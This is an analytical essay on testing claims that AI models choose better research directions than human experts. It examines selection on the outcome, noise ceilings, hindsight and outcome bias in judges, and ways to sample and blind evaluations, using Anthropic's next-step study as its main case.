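# Testing claims that AI models choose better research directions than experts: selection effects and hindsight bias

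## What the claim says and what a test of it needs

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is skill at choosing problems, directions and experiments before anyone knows their results. AI models already write much of the code and run many of the experiments at the companies that develop them. Since 2025, developers and academics have been testing whether the models also have research judgment, and whether they have more of it than human experts. The result is often a single percentage, the share of cases in which the model picked the better next step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives such a figure in *When AI builds itself*, its 2026 account of how far it has automated its own work.

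A lab could hand decisions to a model because of a number like that, but so far labs have mostly left them to people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's coding agents write. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This may change, since OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic counts research taste as a human advantage only "for now".

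Forecasters also need to know how fast models' experimental judgment is improving. Computing power for experiments is scarce, so a lab that picks better experiments makes more progress with the same chips. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) put their estimate of the rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, and its median date for artificial superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9. They rightly call this a naive extrapolation, but it shows how much the forecast depends on a parameter that forecasters had until then set by expert judgment.

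### Four things the percentage leaves open

Suppose a lab wants to improve a small language model's mathematics and can do only one full training run this month. Method A trains the model on worked solutions that a larger model wrote. Method B has the model attempt problems and rewards correct answers. The researcher in charge picks A. An AI model given the same project notes picks B.

A decision point is a moment in a project when at least two directions are open and someone must choose one. The model's win rate is the share of decision points at which its choice was judged better than the human's. Whether a win rate of 60% is good depends on which decision points were included, what the model and the human each knew, which human the model was compared with, and how the better choice was determined.

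The choice of which decisions to compare can produce almost any win rate by itself. If the researcher took the better method at 70 of the hundred points and the worse one at 30, a coin flipped in place of the AI model should beat the researcher about 15 times, lose about 35 times and agree the rest of the time. On just the 30 points where the researcher went wrong, the coin would still win about 15 times but never lose. Selecting cases by how a choice turned out is called selection on the outcome, and it distorts any comparison made on those cases. Anthropic's figure comes from moments when the researcher had taken a detour, which is why the company warns that the comparison is not like-for-like.

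Either side may have information the other lacks. The researcher who picked A may have known that a colleague had tried something like B in the spring and given up, even though no transcript mentions it. The model may also have information the researcher lacked. If its training data includes a later paper comparing A with B, it can recall the answer instead of working it out. Leakage means information about the answer reaching the model through training data, a search tool or the wording of the question. Leakage through wording is easy to overlook. For example, a question that describes A as "an initial attempt" reveals the answer by implying that A fell short.

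A test also has to define "experts", which might mean the person who made the original choice, a typical specialist, a panel, or the best performer in a group. The definition can change the result. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and reported two human scores for the same 45 questions. The first came from a majority vote of five researchers per question. The second used the best performer on each topic and was 11 points higher, but it was inflated because they picked the best performers using the test itself. A model that scored between the two would beat experts by one measure and fall short by the other. The result also depends on how much effort the experts make. These researchers averaged nine minutes per answer, and someone about to commit a month of computing would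 presumably think for longer.

The ground truth is whatever a test uses to decide which choice was better. For the two training methods, it could be each method's score on a mathematics exam, the opinion of three senior researchers, or the number of citations to a paper on each method. Method B could score higher on the exam but its paper could get fewer citations. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preferences of experienced researchers as ground truth because much of AI safety research has no clear measure of success.

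### Why a measured result does not settle everything

If A reached 61% on the exam and the AI model had preferred B, the 61% does not show which direction was better, because the lab ran only A. B's score is a counterfactual outcome, meaning the result that a direction nobody pursued would have produced. Records of past projects are missing many such outcomes. Statisticians use the term selective labels when outcomes exist only for the options that an earlier decision-maker chose.

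One way around this is to give a judge, human or machine, the whole record and ask which choice was better. Two biases can then affect the judgment. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it. After A fails, for example, the warning signs seem to have been there all along. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. The two often occur together, but a judge can show outcome bias alone, for example by granting that nobody could have foreseen the failure and still marking the researcher down for it.

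A lab that tries both directions still sees only one result for each. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines good judgment as picking the direction with the higher expected outcome, E[*U* | *h*, *c*], where *h* is everything in the record up to the decision point, *c* is one of the two directions (*c₁* or *c₂*), and *U* is the measure of the outcome. Expected outcomes can't be observed, so the paper labels the direction with the higher realized value of *U* as correct and counts how often a model's choice matches the label. A single realized value depends partly on luck, so the direction labeled correct may not be the one with the higher expected outcome.

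To see how much luck matters, suppose B is better by one exam point on average, and repeated runs of either method vary around their average with a standard deviation of one point. If the scores are normally distributed, the difference between one run of B and one run of A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. B then scores higher with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 76%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge who knew that B was the better method would match the label 76% of the time, and no honest judge could do better.

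This limit is the noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect judge could reach when single outcomes depend partly on luck. It drops quickly as the options get closer in quality, and with a true gap of a tenth of a point it is 53%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore poor when the options differ widely but near the ceiling when they differ only slightly, so a score published without an estimate of the ceiling is hard to interpret. Repeating each run and averaging the results raises the ceiling but requires more runs. Jaffe and Sherburn re-ran 24 experiments nine times each just to estimate how much of the error in predicting results was unavoidable.

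### Three different skills

"Better research judgment" can refer to at least three abilities, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

Problem choice is deciding what to work on, such as whether the lab should improve the model's mathematics or make it cheaper to run. Experiment choice is deciding what to run next once the lab has settled on mathematics. The best choice may be a two-hour check of whether the exam is sound, rather than A or B. Outcome prediction is narrower still, because someone supplies A and B and the only task is to predict which will score higher.

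In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) distinguish strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is choosing experiments, and compare them to a climber's choice of mountain and route. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but measure only the parts that come after the problem is chosen.

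Outcome prediction is the easiest of these skills to test, because the options are given and a benchmark can be used to determine which one did better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) defines comparative empirical forecasting as predicting which of two candidate ideas for a given research goal will perform better on a benchmark. Wen and colleagues ask the same kind of question, such as which of two jailbreaking methods (ways of getting a model to break its safety rules) will succeed more often.

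Predicting results well helps with choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can foresee a result does not need to use computing power to obtain it. But someone who predicts well can still choose badly. Kanke notes that a small experiment is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance. A lab that always ran whatever seemed most likely to succeed would spend its budget confirming what it already believed. A working researcher also has to come up with the options, and a test that supplies two of them skips this step.

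Problem choice is the hardest to test, because the payoff may take years and two problems can rarely be judged by the same measure. Anthropic reports progress on next steps but says that large gaps between Claude and skilled humans persist in problem choice. It argues that these gaps may not matter much. Ideas that change the field arrive years apart, most progress in between is incremental, and a model that is good at the incremental part could speed research up a great deal while people go on choosing the problems. That is a reasonable argument for caring about experiment choice, but it gives no reason to think that a model that chooses good next steps will also choose good problems. Mahajan and colleagues list the relation between strategic and tactical taste as an open question. Jaffe and Sherburn still needed an answer for their forecast, which moved superintelligence to 2028.9, so they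 assumed that the parts of taste they had not measured, including problem choice, improve as fast as the parts they had. They note that this assumption could make their result overstate the pace.

### The main test designs

Existing evaluations differ in three ways. They can be retrospective, using decisions whose results already exist, or prospective, with choices made before any results exist. They can judge those choices against actual results or expert opinion. They can also test the model's judgment alone or require it to carry out what it chose. If it has to do both, an agent can choose a good direction and still score poorly because it wrote faulty code.

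| | Ground truth: realized results | Ground truth: expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective, judgment alone | Taste-Bench, by Pan and colleagues | SoundnessBench, described below |
| Prospective, judgment alone | TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn | TASTE, by Baig and colleagues |
| Prospective, with implementation | RE-Bench, described below | Ideas carried out by researchers, described below |

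Four benchmarks have similar names. Taste-Bench, from *The Tasteful Agent*, takes its questions from decision points in the recorded work of AI agents. In TasteVal, models and human experts design experiments on the same unsolved tasks, and a separate coding agent implements both sets of designs. In TASTE, the question is which of two safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. In TastyBench, which is not in the table, models rank papers by how quickly they gathered citations. Citations are a kind of realized result, though they consist largely of other researchers' opinions.

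In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and labeled them with the conference reviewers' soundness scores. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks with fixed metrics, in which an agent must both decide what to try and make it work. The closest case to expert opinion after implementation is a study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, cited by Kanke, in which researchers carried out ideas that models and people had proposed, and expert reviewers then scored the finished projects. The table has no row for retrospective tests with implementation, because a model that carries out its own choice produces new results, which makes the test prospective.

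Some designs don't fit neatly into one column. Anthropic's judge was a model that had seen how each session ended, so its verdicts are opinions informed by results. Kanke had agents forecast and rank their own experiments before any experiment ran, then compared the forecasts with measured results and the rankings with the views of model auditors who had seen those results.

Cost explains much of how the field has filled this grid. Pan and colleagues extracted 502 questions automatically from work that agents had already done, and Wen and colleagues collected 1,585 test pairs from conference papers. TasteVal has eight tasks, and each attempt by a human expert cost $9,123 on average. Jaffe and Sherburn observe that most dedicated tests of research judgment are retrospective.

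## Choosing which decisions to test

Anthropic built its next-step study from its own researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. The researchers were using the coding agent on open-ended investigations, such as tracing the cause of repeated training crashes or a disappointing benchmark score. From each session, Anthropic picked a moment when the researcher took a direction that "sent the session sideways before it eventually got back on track", which gave 129 moments. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

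Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Opus 4.6 scored 55%, Opus 4.7 scored 59%, and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, scored 64%. Anthropic also had a model write an "ideal" next step after seeing the whole session, and treats the score of those answers as a practical ceiling.

Anthropic warns that the comparison is not like-for-like, because every one of these moments was a detour. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

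*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post about the study, correctly describes how Anthropic selected the 129 moments but still concludes that at 50% a human researcher's taste is no longer better than the AI's. That would follow if the moments were typical of the researchers' decisions, but Anthropic chose them because the researchers had taken a wrong turn.

### What two equal choosers would score

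Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good at choosing next steps. At each decision point, the quality of each one's choice is a random number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Over all decision points, each makes the better choice half the time.

A test might keep only the points where the researcher's choice fell in the worst third of the scale, between 0 and 1/3. The model's choices at those points still range over the whole scale, so the model beats a choice of quality *h* with probability 1 − *h*. The researcher's average quality at these points is 1/6, so the model wins at 5/6 of them, or 83%. Where the researcher's choice fell in the best third, the average quality is 5/6 and the model wins only 1/6 of the time. In the middle third, it wins half the time.

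The model is exactly as good as the researcher throughout. It wins 83% of the first group because the test compares the researcher's worst decisions with the model's ordinary ones. This is regression to the mean. When someone picks out extreme results, a second, independent draw will usually be closer to average.

Independence is too strong an assumption here, though. The researcher and the model work from the same notes, and a misleading log file could fool them both. To allow for this, let the quality of the researcher's choice, *H*, and of the model's choice, *M*, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the researcher's choice has quality *h*, the model's choice has mean ρ*h* and standard deviation √(1−ρ²). It beats the researcher's when it lands more than *h* − ρ*h* above its own mean. Dividing that gap by the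 standard deviation and simplifying gives

P(*M* > *H* | *H* = *h*) = Φ(−*h*·√((1−ρ)/(1+ρ))).

For equally good choosers, the formula gives these win rates for the model:

| Correlation ρ | Researcher's choice one standard deviation below average | Researcher's choice one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 41% |

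The selection effect weakens as the model's errors correlate more strongly with the researcher's. At a correlation of 0.8, a model no better than the researcher would win 63% of these bad moments, almost exactly Mythos Preview's score. Anthropic doesn't estimate the correlation, but it could be high, because the researchers were already working with a Claude model and people tend to follow such advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which professional analysts chose the option their AI agent favored 86% of the time.

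Each row of the table sums to 100%, because Φ(−*x*) + Φ(*x*) = 1. The same holds for any two groups of decisions that mirror each other around the average, such as the worst and best thirds. This gives a rough check that doesn't require knowing ρ. If the model and the researcher are equally good, the model's win rates on the researcher's bad moments and on the equally extreme good moments should add up to 100%.

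Anthropic's figures of 64% and 20% add up to 84%. That total overstates how well the models did as a group, because the 64% is the best model's figure and the 20% covers several models. If detours and strong moves were mirror images, a total below 100% would mean that the models choose worse than the researchers overall.

But the detours and strong moves may not be mirror images. Both of the following cases assume a correlation of 0.5 between the quality of the model's choices and the researcher's. A model that chooses as well as the researcher would win 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves if the typical detour was 0.6 standard deviations below the researcher's average and the typical strong move 1.5 above it. A somewhat worse model could get nearly the same results with symmetric groups. If its choices were on average a fifth of a standard deviation worse than the researcher's,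 it would win 64% of the moments one standard deviation below the researcher's average, 21% of those one standard deviation above, and 42% overall. We therefore can't determine from the published numbers whether the model chooses as well as the researcher or somewhat worse.

Anthropic ran the 127 strong moments as a check on judge bias, and they are useful for that. A judge that preferred whatever a model had written would have favored the models there too. But the check could miss a milder bias. If bias raised the models' win rate by five points everywhere, the 20% would be 15% without it, and nobody would notice this from the result.

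### Combining the two groups

What would the model's win rate be over all of a researcher's decisions? If a share *q* of them are detours and the rest are strong moves, the two published figures give

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) = 0.20 + 0.44*q*.

This reaches 50% when *q* is 0.30/0.44, or about 68%, so the model would match the researcher overall only if about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. Anthropic does not report how common detours are, but a researcher who went wrong that often would have trouble finishing projects. If a quarter of decisions were detours, the model's overall win rate would be 31%.

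This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of Mythos Preview's true win rate. The 20% is a single figure for several models, and Mythos Preview may well have won more than 20% of the strong moments. If it won 30% of them, the break-even share of detours would fall to 59%, and if it won 36%, the share would fall to half.

The formula also assumes that every decision is either a detour or a strong move. Most decisions in a real project are probably neither. Suppose a fifth are detours, a fifth are strong moves and three-fifths are ordinary choices. If the model won half of the ordinary choices, its overall win rate would be 47%. If it won 60% of them, its overall win rate would be 53%. So whether the model beats the researcher could depend mostly on ordinary choices, which Anthropic did not test.

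### What a fixed set of cases can show

Anthropic defends the study by arguing that the 129 moments are realistic situations in which the right next step is not obvious, and that the human's choice is a useful yardstick for comparing models over time. Every model is tested on the same moments and compared with the same human choices, so any advantage the selection gives one model should apply roughly equally to the others.

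I think this defence mostly works for what it claims. If the detours were all one standard deviation below the researcher's average, we can use the normal model above to convert the scores into win rates over all decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% then corresponds to a rise from 32% to 42% if the correlation is 0.5, or from 38% to 51% if it is 0.8. The newer model is better than the older one by roughly ten points or more in both cases, but it has caught up with the researcher only in the second.

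The sample is small enough for chance to matter. With 129 moments, the 95% interval is about 56% to 72% for Mythos Preview's 64%, and about 42% to 60% for Opus 4.5's 51%. If the two models had faced separate sets of moments, the 13-point gap between them would have a margin of error of 12 points. This suggests real progress, but its size is very uncertain. The five-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance.

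Because both models faced the same moments, they can be compared moment by moment, which is a sharper test. Mythos Preview beat the researcher at about 17 more moments than Opus 4.5 did. The strength of that evidence depends on how often exactly one of the two models beat the researcher. If that happened at 35 moments, Mythos Preview won 26 of them and Opus 4.5 won 9, which would be strong evidence of a difference. If it happened at 64 moments, the split was about 40 to 24, and the evidence is borderline. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't run this test.

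Even a clear gain on these moments might not reflect better judgment. The researcher's direction turned out badly in every one, so a model can raise its score just by becoming more contrarian. A model that always suggested stopping to check the setup would do well on detours, but it would talk researchers out of good ideas on the strong moments. Anthropic could largely rule this out by publishing each model's results on the 127 strong moments separately. If Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.5 on those too, contrarianism would be a poor explanation for the gain.

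The test might also be biased against some models. Suppose a researcher took a detour because the Claude model in the session recommended it. If Anthropic later tests the same model on that decision, it will tend to recommend the detour again and lose, while a newer model with different tendencies has a better chance. Part of the newer model's lead would then come from the choice of sessions.

### Drawing a fairer sample

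The simplest remedy is to sample at random from all decision points, which requires a list of them. Someone who makes this list already knowing how a session ended will notice the decisions that went wrong and overlook the ones where the researcher chose well. The person or model making the list should therefore read each transcript from the beginning and mark each decision point before reading on.

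Random sampling takes a lot of work, because many of the sampled decisions will be dull. Distinguishing a true win rate of 60% from 50% takes about 200 decision points, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes nearly 800. Ties increase these numbers. Random sampling also gives a two-minute check the same weight as a month-long training run, so a lab that cares about its computing budget may want to weight decisions by how much compute they use.

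A lab that wants to test only hard decisions can still select them by features visible beforehand. It could take every decision where the planned run would cost more than some amount, the researcher's notes list at least two options, or two colleagues disagreed before the run. These features don't depend on how well the researcher then chose, so two equally good choosers would still each win half the time. This would give Anthropic the challenging, non-obvious situations it wanted without selecting for human error.

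The lab should also set its rules before any model answers, including the rules for excluding cases. Mythos Preview's 64% is about 83 wins out of 129. Someone who had seen the results could raise the score to 70% by dropping ten losses as too ambiguous to judge, and each exclusion might seem reasonable.

If a lab studies researchers' mistakes, it should study the model's too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two case studies in which agents tried to produce machine learning papers. According to its log analysis, the agents could not effectively backtrack from failing approaches and struggled to find new ideas once their first hypotheses had failed. A lab could cut such logs off just before the agent went wrong and ask researchers what they would do next. The researchers would probably win most of these comparisons because the cases were selected for the agent's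 mistakes, just as models do well on cases selected for researchers' detours.

Neither result would mean much without the other. If Mythos Preview and the researchers choose equally well, each should beat the other equally often at the other's detours, as long as the lab picks equally bad detours from both. If Mythos Preview beat the researchers at 64% of their detours and the researchers beat Mythos Preview at 75% of its detours, the researchers would look like the better choosers. The researchers would have to choose without having seen how Mythos Preview's run ended.

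When a lab tests several kinds of decisions, it should report the win rate for each kind and how common that kind is. Readers can then calculate the overall rate instead of guessing at *q*, as in the calculation above. A lab whose researchers take more detours than Anthropic's can calculate its own overall rate by combining the reported win rates with its own frequencies.

The lab can estimate the overall win rate by weighting each tested decision by one over its inclusion probability, the chance that the sampling procedure would pick it. Suppose a log contains 1,000 decision points, of which 100 are detours. The lab tests all the detours and a random tenth of the other 900. The model wins 64 of the 100 detours and 36 of the 90 other decisions. Its raw win rate is 100 out of 190, or 53%, so it seems slightly better than the researchers. But each of the 90 stands for ten decisions, so the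 model's estimated wins over the whole log are 64 + 360, or 424 out of 1,000, which gives a corrected win rate of 42%.

Weighting widens the margin of error, here to about nine points, because most of the estimate rests on just 90 decisions. It also can't correct for decisions that had no chance of being selected. Anthropic could estimate how common detours and strong moves are in its logs and reweight its two samples accordingly, but it would still have to test the ordinary decisions.

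### Filters that act before the sampling

Researchers abandon many ideas early, and journals and conferences reject others, so a test built on published work mostly omits them. This omission can favor the human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

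The models' failure on questions is hard to interpret because a scholar's published questions are the ones that seemed worth years of work and then got past referees. They resemble the best third in the example with two equal choosers, so a model with exactly the same taste as the scholar would usually lose to them. The models' win on study design is more impressive, at least as far as selection goes, because the work they beat had already been selected in the same way.

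The selection in TasteVal also favors the humans, though it is disclosed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each as the baseline. With three experts on a task, a fourth participant of equal skill would beat the best of them only a quarter of the time. A model that beats this baseline has therefore done more than match a typical expert.

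A test that takes decisions from a log and requires a measured result for both directions, as Taste-Bench does, must exclude every decision where nobody went back to try the alternative. Researchers are more likely to go back when their first choice disappoints, so excluding the other decisions can unintentionally reintroduce selection on the outcome.

Another common filter keeps only the cases on which the judges agree. Excluding disputed labels is sensible because they are an unreliable ground truth, but the filter also favors easy cases, since judges agree on those more often. Suppose half of all decisions are clear and half are close, and each judge picks the better option 90% of the time on clear decisions and 55% of the time on close ones. Three judges working independently will be unanimous on 73% of the clear decisions and 26% of the close ones, so clear decisions will make up about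 three-quarters of a test that keeps only unanimous cases.

A chooser as accurate as one of these judges would pick the better option 72.5% of the time over all decisions, but 81% of the time on the filtered set. The filter also leaves unreliable labels on close decisions, since all three judges are wrong on more than a third of the close decisions that remain. A lab that uses this filter should report how many decisions it removed and how the model did on them, scored against the majority view.

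## Keeping the result from swaying the judge

The judge in Anthropic's next-step study was shown how each session ended, including that the researcher's direction had gone badly and what had put the session back on track. Experiments on people suggest that such knowledge changes their verdicts even when they try to ignore it.

### What knowing the result does to people

In the classic experiment, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students a short passage about the fighting between British troops and the Gurkas in Nepal in 1814. The students estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence giving a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read a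 false ending.

Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average for a Gurka victory was 21% without an ending and 38% among students who read that the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Reporting an outcome raised its judged probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

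The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated this fact 5.8 for relevance on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurka victory rated it 4.1. A judge explaining why a research step was a mistake may likewise cite warning signs that looked unimportant at the time.

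Fischhoff then asked new participants to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, participants guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those guesses were 8.7 points too high. This last task is closest to judging a researcher's decision because both require working out what someone else could have foreseen.

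Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found the same effect when people evaluated scientific results. Participants read descriptions of experiments. Those who saw the actual results found them less surprising, and expected them to replicate more often, than those who considered the same results as hypothetical, according to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023).

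Attempts to reproduce these findings have had mixed results. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's study, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome, using 890 people, and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated the first of the experiments on scientific results, using 608 people, and FORRT reports an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, an effect of that size means that a random person who knows the result will rate it higher than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time.

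Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in their two experiments on research findings, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Rubin quotes in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, expected researchers who had registered their predictions in advance to be less prone to the bias. Among 351 people presenting conference posters, registration was unrelated to how expected the results seemed afterwards, and the team concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. A lab therefore has to measure the bias in its own judges, because it can't assume that they have it or that it is as large as Fischhoff found.

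The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) had 20 students rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

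The students knew the 8% risk in both versions, so they did not need to infer it from the result. The students the researchers asked also agreed that outcomes should not count. In another experiment, on monetary gambles, participants rated a person's thinking as better when the option that person had rejected turned out badly.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people and found that the outcome shifted ratings of the decision by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. If a random person who read of a success were paired with a random person who read of a death, the first would rate the decision higher 71% to 78% of the time. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations.

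The two biases can also reinforce each other. In ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* found that after a harmful outcome, people thought the harm had been more probable and then judged the person responsible as more negligent.

### How the ending changes a verdict on next steps

Suppose a judge who read only the project notes would give training method A, the researcher's choice, a 50% chance of working and method B, the AI model's choice, a 45% chance. That judge would side with the researcher. If the judge then learns that A failed, and this raises the judged probability of failure by Fischhoff's average of 10.8 points, A will seem to have had only about a 39% chance. The judge will now side with the model, even though the researcher made the better choice given what was known at the time.

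A shift of this size reverses a verdict only when the options are close. They may have been close in many of Anthropic's 129 moments, since the right next step was not obvious.

A judge who knows how the research turned out can mistakenly favor suggestions that resemble what worked. Suppose a training run keeps crashing, and the researcher spends a morning adjusting the learning rate before finding a corrupted data file. A model that suggests checking the data will look insightful, even if the logs at the time gave more reason to suspect the learning rate. This error favors the model when the researcher took a detour, because the researcher's step was not the one that worked, but it favors the researcher when their move was strong.

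The judge may also penalize reasonable exploration. An hour's check with a 30% chance of saving a month-long training run is well worth running, but it finds nothing seven times out of ten, and a judge who sees only that result may call it a detour. The judge may also overlook that a failed attempt supplied the clue that solved the problem. These errors count against whoever chose the step that was carried out. In Anthropic's study that is always the researcher, because the models' exploratory suggestions were never tried.

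A model may also propose a third path that nobody tried, so the judge has to imagine how it would have gone. If the judge takes the path that worked as the standard, the third path will score badly, however good it was. If the judge compares it with the researcher's failed detour, it may score too well, because the judge won't imagine the bugs that a real experiment runs into. So on detours the error can favor either the model or the researcher, but on strong moments the untried path is compared with a known success and will usually lose. The error can also distort comparisons between models, since a model with unusual ideas will match the record less often than a conventional one.

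The judge's knowledge of the outcome probably raised the models' win rate on the detours, where the best model scored 64%, and lowered it on the strong moments, where the models scored about 20%. Regression to the mean also raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the two effects can't be separated using the published numbers. If the judge's bias was equally strong in both groups, the sum of the two win rates is still about right, but the 64% is too high.

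Anthropic's check on judge bias is the models' low score on the strong moments, but this can't reveal whether outcomes swayed the judge. A judge swayed by outcomes would also score the models low there, because the researcher's move had turned out well.

The same problem affects Anthropic's practical ceiling, because both the writer and the judge of the "ideal" next steps knew how the research turned out. Even a researcher with perfect judgment could not expect to match those steps without knowing the outcome. The gap between Mythos Preview's 64% and this ceiling therefore overstates how much better a model's judgment could get.

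### When the result is useful evidence

An obvious objection to blinding the judge is that a judge who knows the outcome has more information. A blind judge might share the researcher's mistaken belief that the learning rate was causing the crashes, and then mark the model down for correctly disagreeing.

This is a real drawback of blinding. But the result bears differently on which step was the better choice given what people knew at the time and on which step would have led to the better result. Claims about research judgment concern the first question. In *Prejudices about Bias* (1985), Fischhoff notes that good decisions can have bad outcomes and vice versa, so in an unpredictable field the result of one decision can't settle how good the decision was.

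A blind judge answers the first question, but its answer reflects any misconceptions common at the time. Running both steps and measuring the results answers the second. Over many decisions, this also provides considerable evidence about the first, because luck averages out. Anthropic's judge answers a mixture of the two, because it had the result of the researcher's step but had to guess the result of the model's.

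Baron and Hershey explain when a judge may properly consider the outcome by distinguishing information that only the decision-maker had, information that only the judge has, and information that both share. If the researcher had reasons that aren't in the log, such as a colleague's failed attempt at method B, a good result is some evidence that those reasons were sound. If the judge knows everything the researcher knew, the result gives no further evidence about the quality of the choice. A lab can get closer to the second situation by having researchers write down their reasons when they choose.

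People also learn about the world from results. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four times, putting the ball back each time, and gets two red and two blue. The fifth draw is blue. The estimated chance of drawing blue should now be above 50%. If every mix was equally likely at the start, it rises from 50% to 57%. In the same way, one failed run with method A should make a lab somewhat less optimistic about the next one. But the failure doesn't make the original decision worse, just as the fifth draw doesn't make 50% a bad estimate after the first four.

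Fischhoff acknowledged that some of the shift in his first experiment could have been legitimate learning of this kind. His other two experiments are harder to explain this way, because participants had to set the outcome aside and mostly failed.

### When the judge is a model

All of these experiments tested people. A language model could be more or less prone to the same biases, and Anthropic's published figures don't show how strongly the ending affected its judge.

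Logs of finished projects may make the problem worse, because they often end with a summary of why the solution worked. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Wong (1995) in which people read the results of 12 studies of teaching methods and found them more obvious when an explanation was attached. The dissertation *I knew it all along* found that reading an article distorted by its author's hindsight can increase the reader's own hindsight bias. If a judge has to see the result, it should see the raw measurement without the closing summary.

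Model judges have a large advantage over human ones because a lab can start a new session with the same model and leave out how the project ended, while a person who knows the ending can't be made to forget it. Anthropic had already prepared the shortened records for the models it was testing, so running the judge on them too would have taken little extra work.

Anthropic's judge was also a Claude model, like every model it assessed, but Anthropic does not say which one. If it was closely related to Mythos Preview, the two may have favored similar next steps, and the judge would have rated Mythos Preview's choices higher because of that similarity. This would have helped the newest models most and could account for part of the rise from 51% to 64%.

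Using judges from several developers and publishing each one's results separately is a better check than hiding the models' names, which would not stop a judge from favoring ideas it would have generated itself. If Mythos Preview led Opus 4.5 by 13 points under a Claude judge but only four under the others, much of the apparent improvement would come from preferences that Mythos Preview shares with the Claude judge.

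### Blinding the judges

Keeping the result from judges altogether is safer than telling them to ignore it. In Fischhoff's second experiment, telling people to ignore the result reduced the average error only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance. He also reviewed published attempts to reduce hindsight bias and overconfidence by fixing supposed flaws in the experiments, for instance by making the task matter more to participants, and reports in *Prejudices about Bias* that none helped consistently. His 2025 review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might.

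The judge should read only the record of what the researcher and the model had before the researcher announced a direction. Someone should check this record for traces of later events, such as a session title added afterwards or a file called "final_fix". A judge who knows that every case is a detour also knows how the researcher's choice turned out, so the lab should shuffle detours, strong moves and ordinary decisions into a single batch.

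**The judge shouldn't be able to tell who proposed what.** Removing the names isn't enough, because in a live session a researcher may type only "try half the learning rate" while a model writes three paragraphs with reasons. Another person or model should rewrite both suggestions in the same style and at the same length, stating what to run, what resources it would need and what each possible result would show.

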